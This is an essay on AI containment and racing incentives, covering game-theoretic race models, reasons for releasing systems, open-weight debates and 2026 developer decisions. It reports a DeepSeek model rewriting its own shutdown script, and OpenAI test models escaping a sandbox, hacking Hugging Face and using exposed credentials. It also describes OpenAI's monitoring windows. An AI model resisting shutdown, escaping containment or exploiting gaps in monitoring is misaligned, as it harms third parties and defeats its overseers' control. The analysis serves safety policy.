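Both teams in this model know the exact probability of disaster and that a disaster would leave them with nothing. With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both had kept to full safety, the leader would still have won and received 1, and the follower would have received 0.5. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this kind of situation a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting.

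e depends on what a company's leaders care about. It is close to 1 for a company that cares only about its profits, because such a company earns little from a rival's success, and low for one whose chief executive would be happy to see a competitor build a safe system. But e does not include the fear that a rival will be reckless whatever anyone else does. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that underestimates the risk sees little harm in cutting corners, so more cautious companies expect it to do so and have less reason to hold back. One sceptical developer can therefore weaken the case for containment even at companies whose leaders believe in the danger.

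The model is very simple. It has a single finishing line, and the teams cannot make a binding agreement. It also assumes that precautions never make a team faster, although in practice they could save a company time by preventing its system from damaging its own servers. The model shows that competition can stop a developer from taking precautions even when it correctly believes in the danger, but the percentages are not forecasts.

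### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range. Take the case where e is 1 and the range is as wide as the capability advantage that full safety would cancel out. If every team knows every other team's capability, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The chance rises because, with more teams, the second-best is likely to be closer behind the best, so the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

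Adding teams makes the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The paper's more surprising result is that the risk is higher when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. If no team knows even its own capability, the average chance of disaster in the same example falls to 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A team that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without that knowledge, it has to consider that it might have won anyway, in which case the cut would only have made its project more dangerous.

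AI companies are somewhere between these cases. They publish test results for the models they release, but outsiders often know little about their strongest internal models. Secrecy may also do harm that the 2013 model leaves out, because companies that want to slow down together need a way to know that the others have slowed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

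### How much competition might speed up development

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to quantify the effect. Gan's model follows three AI companies through a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stood to gain. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning it.

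Slowing down is useful in the model because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime, and what they learn makes every later system less dangerous. A company weighs this benefit against what it would gain by arriving a month sooner. Gan expresses the benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, where 1 per cent is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe risk when the risk is small. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the reduction is at least

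N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second 7.5 per cent. A racing company therefore needs a reduction of about 8.3 per cent before it will wait another month. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough.

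This difference has two causes. When a company speeds up, it improves its own odds of winning by reducing its rivals' odds, which doesn't help the industry as a whole. Each company also counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other companies bear the rest.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
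| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is mostly an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had chosen those figures by judgement. Gan assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate and a doubling of computing power every six months, then set κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model adds the comparison with the other rows.

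The result depends heavily on the assumption that more time for safety research reduces the danger. In the calibration, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller gain than at 75. Below a starting risk of about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the companies settle on the assumed research share. Someone who thinks that AI is fairly safe therefore cannot use these figures unchanged.

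More safety research does not remove the race. If every company put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent under a common rule but would still be 53.6 per cent if the companies raced. Racing companies would use all their remaining computing power for capability research, leaving none for customers. When Gan instead made safety research more productive, racing companies lost between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain by going faster. Better containment might have a similar effect if it made leaders feel safe enough to speed up, although the model does not include containment directly. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would leave the race as fast as before.

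Gan also modelled what happens if one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule. Its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction of 18 percentage points is only 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves, but it would still be an enormous benefit if the inputs were right. However, slowing down worsens the cautious company's odds of winning the prize, and in the model it would do better for itself by speeding up again.

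Sharing discoveries has a much larger effect. If every company published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would bring the arrival date forward for all of them. A company could then no longer win customers from its rivals by moving faster. Each company would also bear the full hazard that its research added, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out criminals who might use the findings, because the hazard it covers is misalignment.

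This seems to conflict with the 2013 model, where equal capabilities (d = 0) are the worst case and the leader takes no precautions at all. The models differ in what a team gains by cutting safety. In the 2013 model, the team pulls ahead even if it started level with the others, whereas in Gan's model, all teams immediately get whatever it discovers by going faster. Partial sharing could therefore be worse than none if it made companies equally capable but still let each keep its next advance to itself.

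### An experiment with human players

Both models assume that the players calculate correctly. Other models let players copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. With unsafe development 1.5 times as fast and a short race, developers are better off all being safe when the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent. But safe play spreads through the population only when the risk is above 78 per cent. When the risk is between these figures, developers drift into unsafe play although all of them would gain from avoiding it.

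In long races, by contrast, safe strategies do well even at moderate risks when the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) also found that unsafe strategies were much less common in networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

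Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into a game in which pairs of people recruited online ran competing companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

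In a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development would each expect about 61 units in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. So in the two riskier groups, both players had good reason to want both to play safe. But each also had good reason to make one unsafe move, because against a rival who always played safe it would win the whole prize, and even in the 90 per cent group it carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

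The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, chose unsafe development more often than the other two. Players therefore did respond to risk, but raising it from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference.

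The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis. In the main regressions, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, a player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the rival had just done so. For a player who had played safe in the previous round and was at an average position in the race, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice. The effect was clear in all the main regressions that included it. In the preregistered type of analysis, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

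The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's risks than that falling behind makes them reckless. When both players had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival had not, that player was more likely to play unsafe again if ahead.

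The game also differs greatly from the situation of an AI company. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The stakes were small, and players had no colleagues or regulator to answer to. Still, many players knowingly took the risk, which the screen showed them each round.

### Commercial pressure in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Shareholders in a newly listed company expect growth, and its share price can react to each delay. If either company's revenue starts to fall behind the other's, its leaders have a strong reason to release a better model soon.

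None of this proves that either company has weakened its containment for money. The listing gave Anthropic more cash, which may even help it pay for precautions. But containment often takes time as well as money, and a company cannot use cash to recover three months in which its rival had the better model.

The value of those months depends on how long the advantage lasts. Askell and colleagues list several benefits of being first. A company can secure scarce chips and researchers, and its customers may find it expensive to switch later. But companies that come second can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries suggest that the benefits of coming second are often larger. In Gan's calibration, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. That is a big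 advantage, but a year is a long lead.

### Whether racing serves the racer

A company might also be wrong to think that racing is in its interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue this mainly about states, but much of their argument applies to companies. They start from the usual case for racing, in which an actor gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

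They first lower the payoff when both sides race, from 2 to 1. Rapid development leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. It also makes testing less useful, since a developer gains little from learning that a system is dangerous if competition prevents the developer from stopping. This applies directly to containment, one of the main ways a developer could respond to a bad test result.

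They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival can erase it by stealing the model. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, and a company that cannot control its system does not benefit from winning.

With these new numbers, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better, by 1 point to 0, if the rival races. So a developer with any doubt about its rival would still race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this effect, arguing that racing convinces others that they must race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race anyway.

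Their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but they show roughly how much a developer's restraint has to influence its rival. If the rival is sure to race when the developer does, holding back is worthwhile if it gives at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. If the rival would hold back 40 per cent of the time even against a racing developer, restraint has to raise this above 60 per cent. Gan's result for a single company is discouraging, since its rivals slowed only part of the way. The public agreement among AI leaders in September 2026 is somewhat more encouraging, because each company learned from it that the others also wanted to slow down, though not whether they would.

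The argument that developers would contain their systems is much stronger if the catastrophe is human extinction. A chief executive who would die in it is obviously better off losing the market to a competitor than accepting a high chance of extinction. But a leader may still go ahead if they think the competitor would run the same risk anyway and their own company would handle it slightly better. Each leader can sincerely believe this about their own company, in which case they all race.

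### Customers, courts and insurers

Companies in most industries compete without abandoning safety. A drug company would also gain by reaching the market first, yet it tests its products. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made it expensive to sell unsafe products. If the same happened in AI, a developer that cut corners would lose sales or pay damages, so cutting corners would no longer give it an advantage.

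Customers such as hospitals and banks don't want systems that delete their files or leak their records, so a developer can win business by offering better controls. In terms of the 2013 model, some precautions would then raise a company's score. This gives companies a reason to contain the systems they sell, especially when a failure would be obvious and would hurt the customer.

Customer pressure for safety works less well for the dangers that containment is mainly meant to prevent. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method if the first serious failure may be irreversible. Many of the people an accident would harm are not customers. Buyers also see only the product, so they have little reason to reward a company for restricting a model used inside its own research department.

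Insurers could do some of what customers cannot. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would want to inspect the company's precautions, including those for internal use, and could charge more if a system had wide access and little supervision. The company would then pay for the danger every year, even without an accident. But Askell and colleagues warn that the harm from an AI disaster could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. An insurer that expects the worst case to bankrupt it has no more reason than the developer to account for the full harm, so insurance is more likely to encourage precautions against expensive accidents than against catastrophes.

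Askell and colleagues also point out that these incentives work slowly. If AI progress is very fast, a company could gain a decisive advantage before customers react or a court rules. But they regard a company that cares only about profit as a worst case. The people who run and staff AI companies usually care about other things too, and these mostly favour caution. They even worry that treating companies as if they cared only about money may help make it true.

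### What a large lead buys

A developer that is far enough ahead can contain its system without falling behind. In the two-team model, the leader chooses full safety when its lead, d, is at least as large as e. With e = 0.5, the lead has to be at least half the progress the developer would give up for complete safety. Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about races with no finishing line, where companies compete to stay in front. The larger the gap, the less the leader gains by trading safety for speed.

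This is a serious argument for wanting a careful company to lead, and such a company might use it to justify moving fast now. But racing to build the lead is itself dangerous. Every company that thinks of itself as the careful one can make the same plan, and if they all carry it out equally well, none gets far ahead. The company also has to decide at some point that its lead is large enough to let it slow down, even though a few more months of speed would always make the lead larger.

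Another way to encourage caution is to make losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model an agreement in which each company promises to give away a share of any extremely large profits if it wins. The winner then keeps less and the losers mind losing less, which works like a reduction in e. Suppose again that d is 0.2 and e is 0.5, and that the companies pledge half the prize to causes they value 80 per cent as much as keeping the money. The effective e falls to about 0.28, the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent.

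In this model, companies gain most from the agreement when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues suggest that the agreement should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up its advantage alone. The plan's main weakness, as they recognise, is that a company that had won a prize this large might be powerful enough to ignore a court order to pay.

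## Reasons for setting a system free on purpose

A developer can believe that its system is dangerous, have no rival close behind, and still release it. In 2016, Sotala listed moral conviction and desperation among the reasons someone might release a system on purpose, along with commercial pressure and confidence in the system's safety. In 2018, Sotala added criminal and terrorist aims. Neither list includes the belief that everyone should have access to AI, although that belief has already helped persuade companies to publish models they can never recall.

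### A system that may have feelings

The philosopher David Gunkel asked in *The Machine Question* (2012) whether machines could have moral standing. If a system had moral standing, confining it for its whole existence might be a serious wrong. Sotala cites Gunkel to show that not everyone will find confinement acceptable. He adds that even a designer who knew a system could not suffer might come to see it as something like a child and feel that it deserved to act for itself. He gives no example of a developer acting on such a feeling.

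Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has experiences. The model's outputs repeatedly include requests for internet access, and tests show that it could break into most corporate networks. Even if the model has rights, they may not include a right to be released. Health authorities quarantine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and few would say that this denies them their rights. But a quarantine is justified only if there is evidence of danger, the patients are treated decently, and they have a way to earn release. A patient can recover and test negative, whereas nobody may ever be able to prove that the model's goals are safe, so its confinement might never end. That possibility is a stronger reason not to build such a model than to free it. A developer that has already built one could pause it or gradually widen its permissions.

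Concern for the model is also a poor reason to publish its weights, because anyone could then run thousands of copies and treat them however they liked, and the developer could not protect them.

### Desperation

In 2012 the economist James Miller argued that a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might release even a potentially dangerous system. In Sotala's account of the argument, this would be rational for someone who mainly valued their own survival, since it would give them a small chance of escaping near-certain death.

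The condition about valuing one's own survival is very hard to meet. Suppose a dying founder has a 2 per cent chance of living through the year. Freeing the system would raise his chance to 10 per cent, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it would kill everyone else. He would gain 8 percentage points, while eight billion people would each lose about 50 percentage points. Releasing the system is rational only if he values each of their lives at less than one fifty-billionth of his own. He could also ask the system for a cure while it is still contained, since it could provide a treatment plan as text.

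Miller later faced a mild version of the choice himself. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* describes his stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain. Surgery would be extremely risky, and he thinks rapid progress in AI might produce a safe treatment within a few years. He still opposes that progress because he thinks it would probably end in human extinction. His case is only a weak test of his theory, because his risk of another stroke is a few per cent a year, far from near-certain death, and he has no system to release.

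War is the harder case because the decision makers may be trying to save others. A government that expects an invader to massacre its population could free a dangerous system out of concern for its citizens, so the calculation about the selfish founder would not apply. Miller suggests that a war over Taiwan becomes rational if countries expect AI to give absolute dominance to whoever controls it. A government that expected to lose that contest could become just as desperate before any fighting began.

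### Crime and terrorism

Most criminals want their tools to obey them. A gang that extorts money from hospitals gains nothing from a system that ignores its instructions, so it has reason to keep some control. The Center on Long-Term Risk's survey of misuse includes the possibility that terrorist groups or even individuals could use automated research to develop superweapons quickly and in secret. These groups and individuals would also need the system to do as they asked. Only someone who wanted destruction for its own sake, or who wanted machines to replace people, would have a reason to set a system free.

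Pinker has argued that such a person is unlikely to succeed. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he grants that an evil genius could build and release destructive robots, but says a chain of improbable events would have to happen first. This is convincing for a villain who has to build an advanced system himself, which would take billions of dollars and a large staff, but less convincing for one who can download it. Criminals can also accidentally lose control of what they release. WannaCry, the malicious software that North Korean hackers released in 2017, behaved in ways they had not expected and earned them little money.

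For both reasons, the danger from criminals depends heavily on what law-abiding developers do with their weights.

### Publishing the weights

A developer cannot take back published weights, but people who favour publication have good reasons. Outsiders can study a model they download without asking its maker for permission. Published models also reach people whom no company would profit from serving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also fears that a few companies will control access to AI, as one company once tried to control access to the web.

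Mozilla's own figures limit two of these arguments. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders can test how a model behaves but often cannot find out why. Open release also spreads power only to people with the hardware to run the models. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the top model.

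One argument against publishing a model's weights is that anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), someone did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. The article compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which people introduced deliberately and then could not remove. It also rejects the argument that publication helps defenders as much as attackers, because the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, and terrorists mostly do not. This objection is more persuasive for biology than for computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it for everyone.

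Because publication is permanent, publishing a model now can be a mistake even when its expected value is positive. Suppose that publishing a safe model is worth 10 units, that publishing a dangerous one does 100 units of harm, and that the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units. Waiting six months reduces the benefit of a safe model to 9 units. If tests were certain to reveal any danger, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55 units. If they would catch only one dangerous model in five, waiting would be worth 4.55 units, still slightly more than publishing now.

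The best reply is that one more open model may change very little. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, the 100 units of harm may happen anyway. Mozilla reports the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open models are on average about four months behind closed ones.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the strongest test of the ideal of openness, because it has said it wants to build AGI and publish it. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was likely to keep its top models open. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) published a transcript of a May investor meeting at which Liang apparently said the same of DeepSeek's strongest future models. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, which came from speech-recognition software. In it, Liang presents openness as part of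 the company's vision and says sharing makes it more likely to achieve AGI. He also says DeepSeek prices its hosted service so low that nobody else can make money by running its models. If so, DeepSeek gives up little revenue by publishing them, and its openness is weaker evidence of idealism than it seems.

In October 2026, DeepSeek published some of the software that runs its models. A DeepSeek engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) said the aim was to help AGI arrive sooner, and that the opponent in AI competition was "the passing time", not other developers. Someone who thinks this way will count every month of containment as a loss, even without a rival.

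On 3 December 2026, however, DeepSeek set conditions on publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will now approve hosted access and publication separately. It will compare each model with others in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in an area of risk | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
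|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | After standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | After further risk analysis, precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | With the same approval, and only if a documented analysis shows a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

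Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that protect its hosted service, because those filters do not come with the weights. About a week before the announcement, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them.

The policy is a real change for a company so committed to openness, since DeepSeek now accepts that it might have to keep its best model to itself. But the committee is internal. Liu (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* that its members come from teams that include management, safety, law and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. The company relies on their judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analyses of L3 models. A model can also move to a lower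 tier without becoming any safer. As soon as another developer publishes something stronger, an L2 model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

OpenAI decides model by model whether to publish weights. On 5 August 2025 it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) announced. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, only as a hosted service. It has continued to sell its leading models this way, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards for release. It could not have kept those safeguards in place if it had published the weights.

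Other supporters of open weights have commercial interests as well as ideals. In an open letter, American technology companies warned that restrictions would undermine competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when more people can run them. These interests don't make the arguments for openness wrong, but they make it hard to say how many developers would publish a dangerous system on principle alone.

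### When people always follow the advice

A system can also gain power while its developer keeps every restriction in place. Miller gives AI his detailed medical history, and it gives him probabilities, treatment plans and advice on diet. "At this point, AI is essentially running my life," he writes. He can still ignore its advice, but that is harder for an employee whose company's AI adviser has never been wrong. Sotala notes that people may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check what a system tells them. He also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedure to the letter to avoid blame for the result. Following a trusted machine would protect them from blame even better.

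A system that can only give advice is nominally contained, because it cannot send an e-mail or spend money itself. But the containment depends on somebody judging the advice before acting on it. If that person approves everything, the system can in effect do whatever they can do. Suppose the staff check 5 per cent of recommendations and recognise a harmful one 60 per cent of the time when they check. Then 97 per cent of the harmful recommendations get through. It would be misleading to call this containment, except in the sense that it guards against the system copying itself elsewhere.

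Publishing weights can't be undone, but the staff can stop asking a system for advice. Critch and Russell doubt that this would always be possible. In *TASRA* (2023), they tell a fictional story in which companies buy software to assist their managers, then let it manage the staff directly, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. By the time everyone agrees that the automated companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Each step is a business decision that a sensible manager might make.

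Sotala's real examples come from trading and weapons. Firms such as Knight Capital let software trade without approval because a person would be far too slow. Knight, which lost $440 million, is an example of a company giving up control over individual decisions in return for speed, but not of a system gaining influence through trusted advice, since nobody was following the program's recommendations. The program was also narrow and faulty, and the firm was able to turn it off.

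The military examples are more borderline. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on systems that shoot down incoming missiles and give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Operators with so little time have little real power to veto it. But these systems carry out preprogrammed steps in a narrow setting, and armed forces accept them because there is no time to deliberate when a missile is incoming. They are therefore poor evidence that a general would let an AI run a whole campaign.

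Sotala also mentions robots that detect hidden snipers and point them out to soldiers. He writes that if the soldiers trust the robot completely, giving it a gun would only remove a formality. This is true if the soldiers shoot without looking, because the robot is then already making the decision. A soldier who looks first can still hold fire if the robot is pointing at a journalist with a camera.

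## What developers have chosen so far

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. Over the following years developers gave their models search engines, web browsers and tools for running code, and by 2026 commercial models commonly had internet access.

By then several developers had models that they considered dangerous, mainly because the models were so good at breaking into computer systems. These developers also had strong rivals and stood to lose money by holding back. Their models were weaker than the ones that writers on boxing had in mind, but the developers' conduct is still a fair test of whether a developer in that position will contain a system.

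### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave access only to a small group of large technology companies whose software many other services depend on, hoping they could strengthen that software in time. According to Anthropic, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

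Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, without waiting for criminals to use it, and gave up the chance to sell its best model to everyone. That counts against the view that developers restrict a system only after an accident. The danger was also unusually easy to believe in, because a company that doubts its model can hack can check the list of software flaws the model has found. No similar list can show whether a model has the wrong goals.

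How much a restricted release achieves depends on how many flaws defenders repair before similar models are widely available. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told Fortune that "vulnerability discovery is outpacing patching". Mozilla reported an estimate that open models were about four months behind closed ones on average. If the same lag applies to hacking, defenders had roughly four months. For example, if they knew of 2,000 serious flaws and could repair 300 a month, 800 would remain when anyone could download a model able to find them.

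Anthropic widened access in June with a safer version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That month the US government, citing cybersecurity, forced the company to suspend the public release of its model Fable. The two sides reached an agreement two weeks later, and Anthropic added a safeguard that it admitted would refuse some "benign requests", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The suspension is therefore evidence of what a government will impose, but little evidence of what Anthropic would have chosen.

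Restrictions of this kind also hinder defenders. Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company Corridor, complained that the White House's restrictions had made models harder to use for defence. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and a system in which advanced hacking abilities are "confined to a small number of selected organizations". A small hospital also needs to repair its software, but it would be left out if only large technology companies had access.

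### The July test at OpenAI

OpenAI had chosen to contain the models involved in its best-known containment failure. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well two of its models could hack, in a test environment that OpenAI (2026) describes as highly isolated, with no direct internet access. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release.

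OpenAI had switched off some of its other safeguards for the test. It ran the models without the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, and it had made the models themselves less likely to refuse. The company needs to know the most that a model could do, and a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless in a test, even though a criminal may later find a way round its refusals.

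The drawback of switching off the safeguards is that the sandbox becomes the only barrier to escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries to escape in one test in 1,000 with its usual safeguards and one in 50 without them, and that the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 20. Switching the safeguards off then raises the rate of escapes from one in 20,000 tests to one in 1,000. To keep the rate at one in 20,000, the company would need a sandbox that fails to stop only one attempt in 400.

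The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. If they are right, OpenAI put too little effort into containing the models, though it had already accepted that it needed to.

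OpenAI had also chosen to concentrate its monitoring on internal use and on its most advanced training runs. It considered these the riskiest because they combine capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not apply the same monitoring to every test in which a model used tools. By that standard, a test seems less urgent to monitor when it is isolated, so the company had less chance of noticing if the isolation failed.

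Accounts of how quickly anyone noticed the activity differ in emphasis. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered it internally, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems by the time the two companies spoke. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to notice what their systems had begun doing in the spring. OpenAI employees said at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together for months before the hack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

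After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It adopted strict controls that it said slowed its research, and brought in two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. This was the most complete publicly known containment of any model in 2026, but OpenAI gave up no sales because the prototype was not for sale. The company announced no similar step for GPT-5.6 Sol.

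### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It halted some testing and other internal work with the model. Axios noted that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

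OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the work the company had paused. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the company moved its safety and alignment research first.

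During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to find out whether the new safeguards worked. In a separate note, it stressed that the step was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Newspaper headlines about a company that had stopped training its AI therefore overstated what had happened. Still, the simplest racing models would not predict even a two-week pause in one kind of training when no rival had agreed to do the same. Altman wrote at the time that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

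Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Brundage had criticised OpenAI for leaning towards release unless there was clear evidence of danger. The new rules instead require clear evidence of safety for work to continue. However, they apply only to individual training runs and tests, not to the decision to release a model, and an agent could do a great deal in the hour before anyone has to stop it.

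#### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. In a hypothetical training run that spent 60 per cent of its computing power on inference, monitoring would add 12 per cent to the total. The company said the overhead varies a lot with the kind of work.

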